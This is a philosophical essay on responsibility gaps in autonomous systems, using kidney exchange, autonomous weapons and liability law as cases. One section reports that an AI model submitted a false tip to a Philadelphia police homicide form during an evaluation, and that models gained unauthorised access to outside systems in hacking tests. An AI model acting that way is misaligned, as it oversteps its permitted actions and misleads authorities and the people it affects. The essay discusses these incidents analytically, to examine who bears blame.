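# Responsibility gaps in autonomous systems: formal accounts of blame and kidney exchange as a test case

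## What it takes to be responsible, and two ways responsibility can go missing

A responsibility gap, sometimes called a responsibility void, is a harmful outcome for which nobody properly bears responsibility. Suppose a computer selects the swaps for a kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. The selection leaves out one patient, who dies months later. An inquiry finds that the doctors, the programmers and the committee that set the selection rules all did what the rules required. Who, if anyone, is responsible for the death?

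### Five things "responsible" can mean

In the 1960s the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and many later taxonomies derive from his. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use four of them: causing an outcome, having a role with duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that Hart gave too little weight to a more basic kind of responsibility, the ability to answer for what one has done. The kidney case therefore raises five separate questions, which can have different answers.

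Causing an outcome is the easiest to establish. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By this test, the computer's selection is a cause, and so are the committee's rules, the shortage of compatible donors and the kidney disease itself.

Deserving blame for an outcome takes more than causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it.

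Owing an explanation is different again. Gardner argues that a rational agent can explain its conduct in two ways. A justification gives reasons that were good enough for the act. An excuse concedes that the reasons for the act were not good enough, but gives good reasons for the fear or confusion that led to it. The staff of the exchange may owe the dead patient's family an account of the selection even if that account shows that nobody did wrong. A printout of the scores would show only what caused the result, so somebody would also have to explain why those scores were worth using.

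Compensation can be entirely separate from blame. Legal liability may include a duty to pay, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence. Porter and colleagues are stricter, treating causation as a precondition of liability. Either way, an insurer could pay the family in full without settling who was to blame.

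The remaining sense of responsibility is a forward-looking duty to prevent harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) retells a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn. A programmer wrote code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole, but never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height, and it crushed a patient. Gotterbarn holds that programmers have a duty to consider such contingencies, whether or not the law requires it. A person can breach this kind of duty even if no one is harmed.

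Most of the argument over responsibility gaps concerns blame, and "responsible" without further qualification usually means that.

### Control, knowledge and excuses

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, which are each necessary and together sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that the person had enough power over the action and its outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person was aware, or could have become aware, of what they were doing and what might come of it.

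Ordinary excuses deny either control or knowledge. Suppose a man on a crowded platform is shoved, so that he falls against a woman and breaks her wrist. He had no control. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, give a familiar example of missing knowledge, in which you sweeten a friend's tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic.

Many philosophers understand control as the ability to have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this view in 1969 with a well-known example. Jones decides by himself to do something, while Black stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Philosophers still dispute the example, and the dispute also applies to most formal definitions of responsibility in group decisions, since they start from the ability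 to prevent an outcome.

Ignorance does not always excuse someone from blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a wall button at a fitness centre, believing it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John has an excuse if he had no way of knowing what the button did. But if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread when the centre hired him, and ignored a warning sign above the button, he would be to blame for the injury. He would still not know what the button did when he pressed it, but he had the chance to find out and an obligation to take it, so the blame for that earlier failure carries over to the injury. The same reasoning applies to lack of control, since a drunk driver may be unable to steer but is to blame for getting drunk.

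It is hard to say how far back this tracing should go. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that if blame always requires awareness, then John is to blame for ignoring the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong, or if his ignorance came from an earlier wrong that he did knowingly. Few careless people have such a moment in their past, so most would be blameless. Most philosophers take this as a sign that the argument contains a mistake. William FitzPatrick replies that laziness or arrogance is enough for blame if the person could reasonably have been expected to find out.

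Accounts also differ on how specific the knowledge must be. On one view, John must have believed that Mary might break her arm; on another, it is enough that he thought somebody might get hurt. The looser standard seems right for organisations. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that an executive need not have foreseen that a particular drilling crew would skip a particular procedure, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Similarly, the committee in the kidney case knew that its rules would leave out some patient, even though it could not have known which one.

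### Moral agency

Both conditions presuppose a moral agent, something with the capacities that make it a candidate for blame. Nobody blames a thermostat for a cold night, even though it controls the temperature of the room. On many accounts, the central capacity is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Normal adults have this ability, but on the usual view very young children and non-human animals do not.

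Most philosophers deny moral agency to existing machines, but on different grounds. Porter and colleagues list the lack of sentience, consciousness, understanding, and the capacity to act for reasons of one's own. Their own argument is that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Others point out that a machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that a language model, which generates text by probabilistically predicting the next token, has no intentions of its own and makes no commitments. We can call its output wrong even if there is no one in the system to blame.

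The argument from choice looks the least secure of these. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has free will if it is an agent with goals, has alternatives open to it, and controls its actions through its own beliefs and desires. For List, whether a system meets those conditions depends on whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it that way. Being made of mindless parts does not rule this out, since human beings are too. If List is right, some AI systems could be able to choose, but that alone would not make them moral agents, because moral agency also requires a capacity for moral thinking.

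A few authors ask how to hold machines accountable instead of whether they are responsible. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed calling artificial agents accountable without calling them responsible. People could modify or delete a program that behaved badly, roughly as an owner corrects a dog. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise recommends finding ways to hold a harmful AI agent to account, or else an entity connected with it, such as its owner. Neither proposal shows that the machine deserves blame. Deborah Johnson also objected to the earlier one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, because it shifts attention from the people who built and used the machine to the machine itself. Her objection applies to at least part of the later proposal too.

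A kidney-matching program is clearly not a moral agent, even by the standard of John Sullins, who is more willing than most to grant that status to robots. He requires a moral agent to appear to understand its duties to others, and software that adds up points and returns the set of swaps with the highest total does not appear to understand any duties.

### Agency gaps and collective gaps

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, distinguish two uses of "responsibility gap". In the first, the agent that would normally bear the responsibility lacks moral agency, as minors, animals and often AI systems do. In the second, a group makes a decision by a procedure that leaves no single agent accountable for the result. The first can be called an "agency gap" and the second a "collective gap".

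An agency gap arises only when whatever caused the harm is not a moral agent and the humans involved have excuses. When a dog bites a postman, there is no gap, because the owner who left the gate open is to blame. But a delivery robot whose route planning keeps changing as it learns might one day cut across a cycle path and knock down a cyclist. The robot is not a moral agent, its owner had no way to steer it, and we can suppose that its engineers could not have foreseen the new route however carefully they tested. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines make such cases more and more common.

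Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a responsibility gap in a group of people, with no machine involved. Ann, Bob and Charles are a salsa team in a competition that requires a woman and a man from each team to appear at the opening ceremony in the same colour. Each of them owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to agree on a colour, each wear a different one, and lose their place. All three are moral agents and chose their own clothes. But whatever Ann wore, both men might have worn something else, and neither Bob nor Charles could have guaranteed a match with her. If being responsible for an outcome means having been able to prevent it whatever the others did, none of them is responsible.

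All three dancers could fairly be blamed for not talking to each other beforehand, as in the example of the unread booklet. But the model begins when they choose their costumes, so it leaves out that earlier failure. Whether a collective gap exists can therefore depend on where the analyst starts the model.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called the difficulty behind collective gaps the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson thought that blaming either the person at the top or the institution as a whole distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and willed.

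The standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to place the blame on any one person. This is a weaker finding than a collective gap, because several people could have acted differently and several may have been at fault, even though it was hard to say who and how much. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, warn against inferring the stronger claim from the weaker one, and argue that many claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are premature. Thompson himself allowed in 2014 that after everyone has received their share of the blame for an oil spill or a financial crisis, the harm can still exceed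 anything for which those people could reasonably answer.

The two gaps have largely separate literatures. On the agency gap, Naumov and Tao cite Matthias and the philosophers who responded to him, and on the collective gap they cite mostly logicians and theorists of group decisions. Nearly all the theorems are about the collective gap, because we can prove mathematically who could have blocked an outcome, but not whether a machine is a moral agent. Who could have blocked an outcome depends on which moves each participant had and what they knew, and we can work that out once someone has written the procedure down.

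The formal work therefore lets an "agent" be a person or a program. A procedure can pass the test for having no gap simply because a program had the power to prevent the harm, even though the agency gap remains. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, at present, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Matthias denied that this is always fair, because a learning machine's makers and owners may have too little control over what it does.

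## The argument that learning machines leave no one to blame

The argument that learning machines create agency gaps dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. He wrote that an ordinary machine's operating manual describes what it will do in normal use, and that an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something else, he held, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, you are responsible if you burn down your house with a candle that worked normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

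No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias's argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so they lack control over it.
3. They are therefore not responsible for the harm it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
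5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias spends most of the paper on the second step. He gives no argument for the fourth, because he treats the gap as a problem about the humans involved.

Matthias accepts that some accidents were nobody's fault long before machines could learn. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss through taxes or insurance. He claims that learning machines turn this occasional exception into a large and growing class of cases.

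He gives four examples. A Mars vehicle films the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, uses those records to choose its route, and drives into a hole. An elevator system that learns a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. A program that reads biopsy images diagnoses lung cancer in a healthy person. An advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. The vehicle's programmer can reply that the learning method was sound, and that the machine gathered the data behind its choice only after it reached Mars. The makers of the elevator and the dog can say much the same.

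### How programmers lose control

Matthias supports the second step with a short history of programming, in which programmers give up a little more control with each new technique. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes every instruction and can read, explain and correct each line, so any error is the programmer's own. A kidney-matching program that adds up points by fixed rules is of this kind.

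Expert systems draw conclusions from written facts and rules. The programmer supplies the rules but no longer decides the order in which the system applies them. Matthias does not find this very worrying, since anyone can still look up a bad rule and fix it.

A neural network is a large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts little by little until the outputs match the examples. It has no written rules to look up, and no single weight holds a fact that a person could read and correct. The trainer can discover what the network has learned only by testing it, and cannot see what it has failed to learn.

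Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from the results of its own actions, can continue after the machine is in use. For example, the elevators in an office tower should learn to wait at the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, and unlearn this when the conference ends. Tests done before delivery are therefore a poor guide to what the system does later. The designer must also permit mistakes, because the system learns which actions are bad by trying them.

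Genetic programming produces software through variation and selection, so a machine generates the final code. Autonomous agents also act in places where their makers cannot watch them, such as somebody's apartment or the internet, and the makers may not learn of a fault until much later. By this stage, Matthias writes, the programmer has gone "from coder to creator of software organisms".

A human supervisor cannot always make up for the lost control. Some machines have more information than their operators, and others act too fast for a person to supervise, such as a program running 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. The cancer program was meant for places with no experienced pathologist, and having one check every diagnosis would make the program unnecessary.

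Society must therefore either stop using these machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Matthias thinks the first option is unrealistic, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify. Blaming the makers anyway would be unjust. He concludes that morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap, but he does not propose one.

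Some modern systems do not fit every step of this history. A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so its makers can keep testing the model the public uses. But they cannot read the weights as they would read a program, and they cannot test every possible request.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an AI-piloted aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow asks who would be responsible for the AI's bombing and rules out the candidates one at a time.

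The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people, in which case they did not make the decision to use it anyway. Even if they gave no warning, an autonomous system is meant to make choices its programmers did not make for it. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after the children have left home.

The commander who ordered the mission seems a better candidate for blame, since armies already hold officers responsible when a shell misses its target. Unlike a shell, though, an autonomous weapon makes some of its own decisions. The more it makes, the less the commander's orders explain what it did, and Sparrow thinks that at some point blaming the commander becomes unfair.

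The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons at all, the option that Matthias had called unrealistic. He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it.

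Sparrow's argument requires a machine that is autonomous enough to relieve humans of responsibility but not enough of a person to bear it. He thinks child soldiers are in a similar position. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, uses the same example to support the opposite conclusion. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, few people would blame the child, but most would blame the officer, who knew that something like this could happen and that nobody could stop it. The chapter suggests that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can be blamed for the same reason.

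### Foreseeing that something will go wrong

The child soldier example suggests a general reply to Matthias. People can predict that a learning machine will sometimes do something unexpected and harmful, even if nobody can predict exactly what it will do. Deploying it anyway may be negligent, or even reckless.

The Cambridge chapter makes this reply using the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment and did not know that a seizure was coming. But they knew that one was possible, weighed that risk against their wish to drive, and got into the car. According to the chapter, this is enough to make them responsible for the injury. The same goes for a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the occupant of a self-driving car. They do not know when or where an accident will happen,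 but they know, or should have found out, that such weapons can kill civilians and that such cars can hit cyclists.

Matthias partly anticipated this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling learning elevators without warning of the dangers, but calls this "a different point" from being responsible for what a particular elevator did on a particular day. He also thinks statistics do not help, because a manufacturer who knows that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance still does not know which elevator will strand which passenger.

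A defender of the gap can say that the negligence reply justifies blame for taking a risk, but not for the harm itself. Suppose two equally careless companies release equally untested robots, and only one of the robots hits a child. If we can blame the companies only for their carelessness, they deserve equal blame, and nobody is to blame for the child's injury.

This defence would also excuse drunk drivers. A drunk driver who kills someone could not have predicted who would die or on which street. Most people still blame the driver for the death as well as for the drinking, just as John is to blame for Mary's broken arm because he threw away the booklet. Blame seems to depend on whether the driver could foresee that kind of harm.

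By that standard, Matthias's examples are weak, because the machines behaved in surprising ways but caused familiar kinds of harm. Anyone who sends a vehicle across rough ground on Mars can foresee that it might fall into a hole. Elevators sometimes keep people waiting, and a heavy toy that runs around an apartment may hit a child, even if no one expected it to gallop. The designers of the cancer program even chose the kind of mistake it would make, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers.

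The Cambridge chapter concedes that a gap may still arise when a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected. Its thesis is only that a lack of control does not by itself create a gap. This disagreement with Matthias is smaller than it first appears, since he does not need every accident with a learning machine to be a gap. The two sides differ mainly over how often the harm is unforeseeable.

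The other possibility is that the harm was foreseeable but the risk was worth taking. The chapter holds that people who take risks accept responsibility for what follows, which seems too strong. Every driver risks hitting someone, but if a child runs into the road in front of a careful driver, we do not normally blame the driver. Suppose a self-driving car has passed extensive tests and crashes much less often than human drivers. When it eventually kills a cyclist, the company may have done nothing wrong, even though it foresaw that kind of death. Whether such a death is a responsibility gap or just an accident depends on what we think is missing when nobody is to blame.

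### Commanders and employers

Anyone who defends the premise about control also has to explain why we hold people responsible for agents they do not control in detail. A general does not decide where each soldier aims, and a shop owner does not watch every delivery. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors in general can be responsible because they are in command.

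Neither comparison fits machines perfectly. The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' negligence concerns compensation more than blame. The commander's case is closer. Under international criminal law, military commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their troops were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But in an ordinary army, the soldier who fires on civilians is also to blame, and the commander's guilt presupposes the soldier's crime. A machine cannot commit a crime, so either the commander would have to carry all the blame or some of it would go unassigned.

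Perhaps nobody has to bear that much responsibility. The Cambridge chapter compares two soldiers. One kills a terror suspect with a pistol. The other orders a drone to fire at the same suspect, but kills someone else because a defect made the drone identify the wrong man. The second soldier seems less responsible than the first, because the mistaken information came from the drone, but is still partly responsible. Sparrow could answer that this supports his argument, because if responsibility shrinks when a machine supplies the information, it might disappear when the machine makes the whole decision.

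I find it hard to see why control should disappear, though, when someone still decides to send the machine out. If control means guiding each action, the second step of Matthias's argument is true, but generals do not have that kind of control either. If it means being able to use the machine or leave it switched off, operators usually have it. The question is then what they should have expected when they switched the machine on, which is the question about foresight again.

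### Blaming the machine

The fourth step, that the machine is not responsible, has fewer opponents. The Cambridge chapter accepts it for present machines, since there is no point in blaming something that the reactions of others cannot affect, but does not rule out that this could change. Suppose a scientist replaced your neurons one at a time over a month with microchips that did exactly the same job. You would not obviously stop feeling pain, so something made of silicon may be able to feel. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and are not responsible for what they do.

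Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, leave open whether an AI system can deserve blame and ask instead whether blaming it could do some good. Their answer starts from what blame does for people.

One traditional purpose of blame is retribution, giving wrongdoers the suffering they deserve. Altehenger and Menges agree with Sparrow that blaming a machine probably cannot achieve this, since there is no good reason to think that blame harms it. They also doubt that retribution is valuable.

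Blame can also change future behaviour. A system could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it, or it could learn directly from many examples of people blaming it. A machine might respond better than a person, since it need not make excuses or blame someone else.

Blame has other purposes that do not depend on how the machine reacts. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. Pedestrians who blame the car can protest that their safety matters, show others which standards they hold, and start a discussion about how cars ought to drive. People blame dead slaveholders for similar reasons, although the slaveholders cannot react. Blame can also mark a change in a relationship. If a program that draws up a household's work schedule starts neglecting the job, the household can stop relying on it, as an employer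 might take the same duty away from a careless butler.

Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons can outweigh it. One such reason is that blaming the machine could distract people from a designer or company that really deserves the blame. They accept this worry but think blaming the machine may sometimes still be justified, for example when a victim needs immediate support and the real culprit is not there.

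If they are right, it makes sense to be angry at the car. But this doesn't refute the fourth step, which is about whether the car deserves the anger. Most of the benefits they describe also seem available to people who make the same complaint against the company that set the car's priorities. Blaming the car adds most when there is no such company or nobody there was at fault, and in those cases there is already a responsibility gap.

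### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener disputes the argument's conclusion in *AI and Responsibility*. He argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them. When a medical program misses a tumour, the patient could reasonably ask for an explanation from the doctor who relied on it, the hospital that bought it, the company that trained it and the regulator that approved it.

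This usefully corrects the picture of a victim with nobody to turn to. Matthias also considers only makers, programmers and operators, so someone else may still be responsible even if all of them have an excuse. The Cambridge chapter allows for collective responsibility.

But Kiener's claim and Matthias's could both be true. All four parties in the medical example might explain themselves fully and turn out to have acted reasonably, which would leave the patient with plenty of answers but nobody to blame. Some victims may mainly want an explanation, and the abundance of answerability would matter more to them than the gap in blame.

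### A false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident in 2026 lets us test these arguments on a real system. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the site's records showed the tip marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

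The harm was therefore slight, which matters for the test because a responsibility gap requires a harmful outcome. One can still ask who would have been to blame if the tip had misled detectives.

Nobody at Anthropic could have known that the model would choose this website or this murder, but the kind of mistake was much easier to foresee. Many web pages contain forms, some of those forms go to public authorities, and a model told to perform tasks on random pages will probably submit some of them. Testing the model on copies of the pages, or without the ability to submit anything, would have avoided the problem. Telling it to stop before submitting might not have been enough. In a separate case that Fortune describes, a model sent forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

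Earlier incidents provide only limited evidence that the false tip was foreseeable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company disclosed three of them on July 30, twelve days after the false tip, and found the fourth in August. All four involved tests that were supposed to run without internet access but had it because of a configuration error. They do not show that anyone had been warned about web forms by July 18. The stronger argument for negligence is that the task sent a model to live pages and told it to act there.

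Anthropic answered for the incident as a company, but late. It told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days later. It also briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government agencies. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), a Philadelphia Inquirer story by Amy Rosenberg, reports that police officials met the company's representatives. The company said it was changing its training, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

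The delay fits Matthias's description of agents that act out of their makers' sight. By September 9, Anthropic had searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and reported no other cases as serious as the four hacking incidents. It contacted the Philadelphia police four weeks later. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's complaint that they had heard nothing for months. People decide how closely to monitor a model and how quickly to tell those it affects, so whatever one thinks about the tip, the argument about unpredictable machines does little to excuse the delay.

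Blame for the tip itself is less settled. Anthropic's report lists the behaviour as Claude submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have", which attributes the mistake to the model. That may be a natural way to describe the model's behaviour, but it also illustrates the worry Altehenger and Menges discuss about drawing attention away from the people involved. The police put the duty on "technology companies" in general. Fortune names nobody who wrote the task, approved the live connection or was supposed to check what the model had done.

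Suppose the tip had reached a detective, who then spent a week questioning an innocent man. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough for blame, whoever let the model submit forms on random live pages would be to blame for the questioning. On Matthias's stricter view, they would be to blame only for running a careless test. If several people each made one part of the decision, there could also be a collective gap, because perhaps none of them could have prevented the tip on their own.

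## What exactly is missing, and whether its absence is bad

Suppose nobody at Anthropic deserved blame for the false tip in Philadelphia. The police could still have wanted an explanation, and somebody could still have had a duty to stop it from happening again. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that writers on "the responsibility gap" often look at only one kind of missing responsibility. They distinguish four gaps with different causes and think that machines that cannot learn can produce them too.

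### Four gaps

In a culpability gap, the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, something goes wrong and everyone who might deserve blame has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an avoidable crash involving a partly automated car. One company built the car, another supplied its digital systems and a third supplied the machine learning. The software also uses data from other drivers, and public agencies set the standards and licensed the driver. Perhaps none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash, because so many parties contributed and the learning software is hard to predict. If people in their position can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful.

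A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to each other why they acted as they did. For example, a patient may ask for the reasons behind a diagnosis that the doctor got from a program. The doctor does not know them, and often the program's designers do not either. The reasons may be unavailable because nobody can follow what the program has learned or because a company keeps its workings secret. This gap can exist even when the diagnosis is correct and nobody is harmed.

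Public officials have a more formal duty to explain themselves to a body that can question them and impose consequences. A public accountability gap arises when they cannot fulfil it. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors were unable or unwilling to explain its mistakes. The cause is mainly organisational. Citizens could once question the case worker who decided their case, but with software, much of that worker's discretion passes to programmers and data analysts whom the public never sees.

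An active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent harm. A manager at a technology company may believe that her job is to make convenient products and that their effect on privacy is someone else's problem. Other people know their duty but cannot carry it out. Soldiers may understand the laws of war but have too little training with a new weapon, or be unable to resist pressure from superiors to use it.

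Closing one of these gaps can leave another open. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator, who was in the car to take over if necessary. If she was negligent, there is no culpability gap, because at least one person deserves blame. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and that Arizona had allowed this to attract technology companies. They think Uber and Arizona may share the blame, and that both owe the victim's family and the public an explanation, which prosecuting the operator does not provide.

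### Wanting someone to punish

In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher described a related problem he called the retribution gap. When someone is badly hurt, people often want somebody punished. If a robot caused the injury, punishing the robot makes no sense, and the people who built or used it may not deserve punishment, so there may be no suitable target for the desire to punish.

A culpability gap can exist without a retribution gap. If an unforeseeable earthquake destroys a well-built bridge, nobody is culpable, and few people look for someone to punish. If a self-driving car runs over a child, people may want someone punished, even if the car's makers were as careful as the bridge's engineers.

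A retribution gap may not be bad in itself. Even someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer should accept that if there was no wrongdoer, nobody has escaped a deserved punishment. The practical danger is that people who cannot find a legitimate target for punishment will scapegoat someone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher for this worry.

### Paying victims without blaming anyone

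The law can already compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. Under strict liability, a farmer whose cows trample a neighbour's crops may have to pay for the damage even if the farmer was not careless. Some lawyers and philosophers propose treating autonomous systems similarly. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, replies that this "solves the wrong problem", because a finding of strict liability does not settle whether the liable person deserves blame.

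The European Union is about to apply liability of this kind to software. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It will cover only products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from 9 December.

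Victims will have to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, but the victim shows that one is likely, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

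These rules would help some of the victims in Matthias's examples. His robot dog learned to gallop only after its maker had sold it. Under the directive, a maker that can still update the dog's software could not escape liability merely by showing that the defect developed after the sale. But the executive who missed a valuable meeting because of the elevators would get nothing, since the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data, and excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with the approach of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

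One legal defence brings back part of Matthias's problem. A company does not have to pay if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If learning machines really have faults that nobody could have found, the people they harm may have nobody to blame and also get no compensation.

The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue people whose fault led an AI system to cause harm, but it withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

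Even well-designed liability rules do little about the other gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may treat compensation as a normal cost of business, and a company that takes a terrible risk pays nothing if nobody happens to get hurt.

### Why a gap might be welcome

A gap in blame may be acceptable if victims receive compensation. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous machines to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this risk. Simpson and Müller argue that we can accept robots on similar terms if their makers reduce the risk of failure as far as technology allows.

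Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but ask who decides which precautions are reasonable. Engineers might in good faith judge themselves blameless by a standard the public would reject. Courts have faced this problem in medical negligence cases, and have tended to stop relying only on other doctors' opinions.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a gap. He starts from tragic choices, in which a person has conflicting moral obligations and wrongs someone whatever they do. For example, a doctor may be able to save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old patient, but not both. Deciding who gets a scarce organ can also be a tragic choice.

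Some philosophers deny that such choices are tragic. They argue that perhaps the doctor has no obligation to save both patients if she cannot, or that perhaps she should simply save the one who would gain more years of healthy life. Danaher answers with a comparison from Bernard Williams. If you believe you got married on a Friday and a calendar shows it was a Saturday, you drop the old belief entirely. But if you want to spend the summer in Aruba and also in New York, going to Aruba does not make you stop wanting New York. Danaher thinks moral obligations are like desires in this respect, so the doctor will still feel that she failed the patient she did not save. He adds that his argument may need only this feeling, even if those philosophers are right.

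The ways people cope with these choices all have drawbacks. People can convince themselves that there was no real conflict, but this requires self-deception and may not last. They can make the choice and take responsibility for it, which brings guilt and often unfair blame. Or they can hand the choice to someone else, who then bears the burden, as Facebook's content moderators do when they look at traumatic material so that other people do not have to.

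A machine can take over a tragic choice without suffering from it. Danaher argues that we get the full benefit only if we accept a responsibility gap and do not trace responsibility back to the people who delegated the choice. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose their capacity for moral judgement.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not reduce anyone's responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who cannot agree on how to split a field and ask an arbitrator to decide. Their choice may be entirely reasonable, and it separates them from the decision about where the boundary goes. The comparison is imperfect because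 the farmers can ask the arbitrator to justify the boundary, while the hospital's patients may have nobody to ask.

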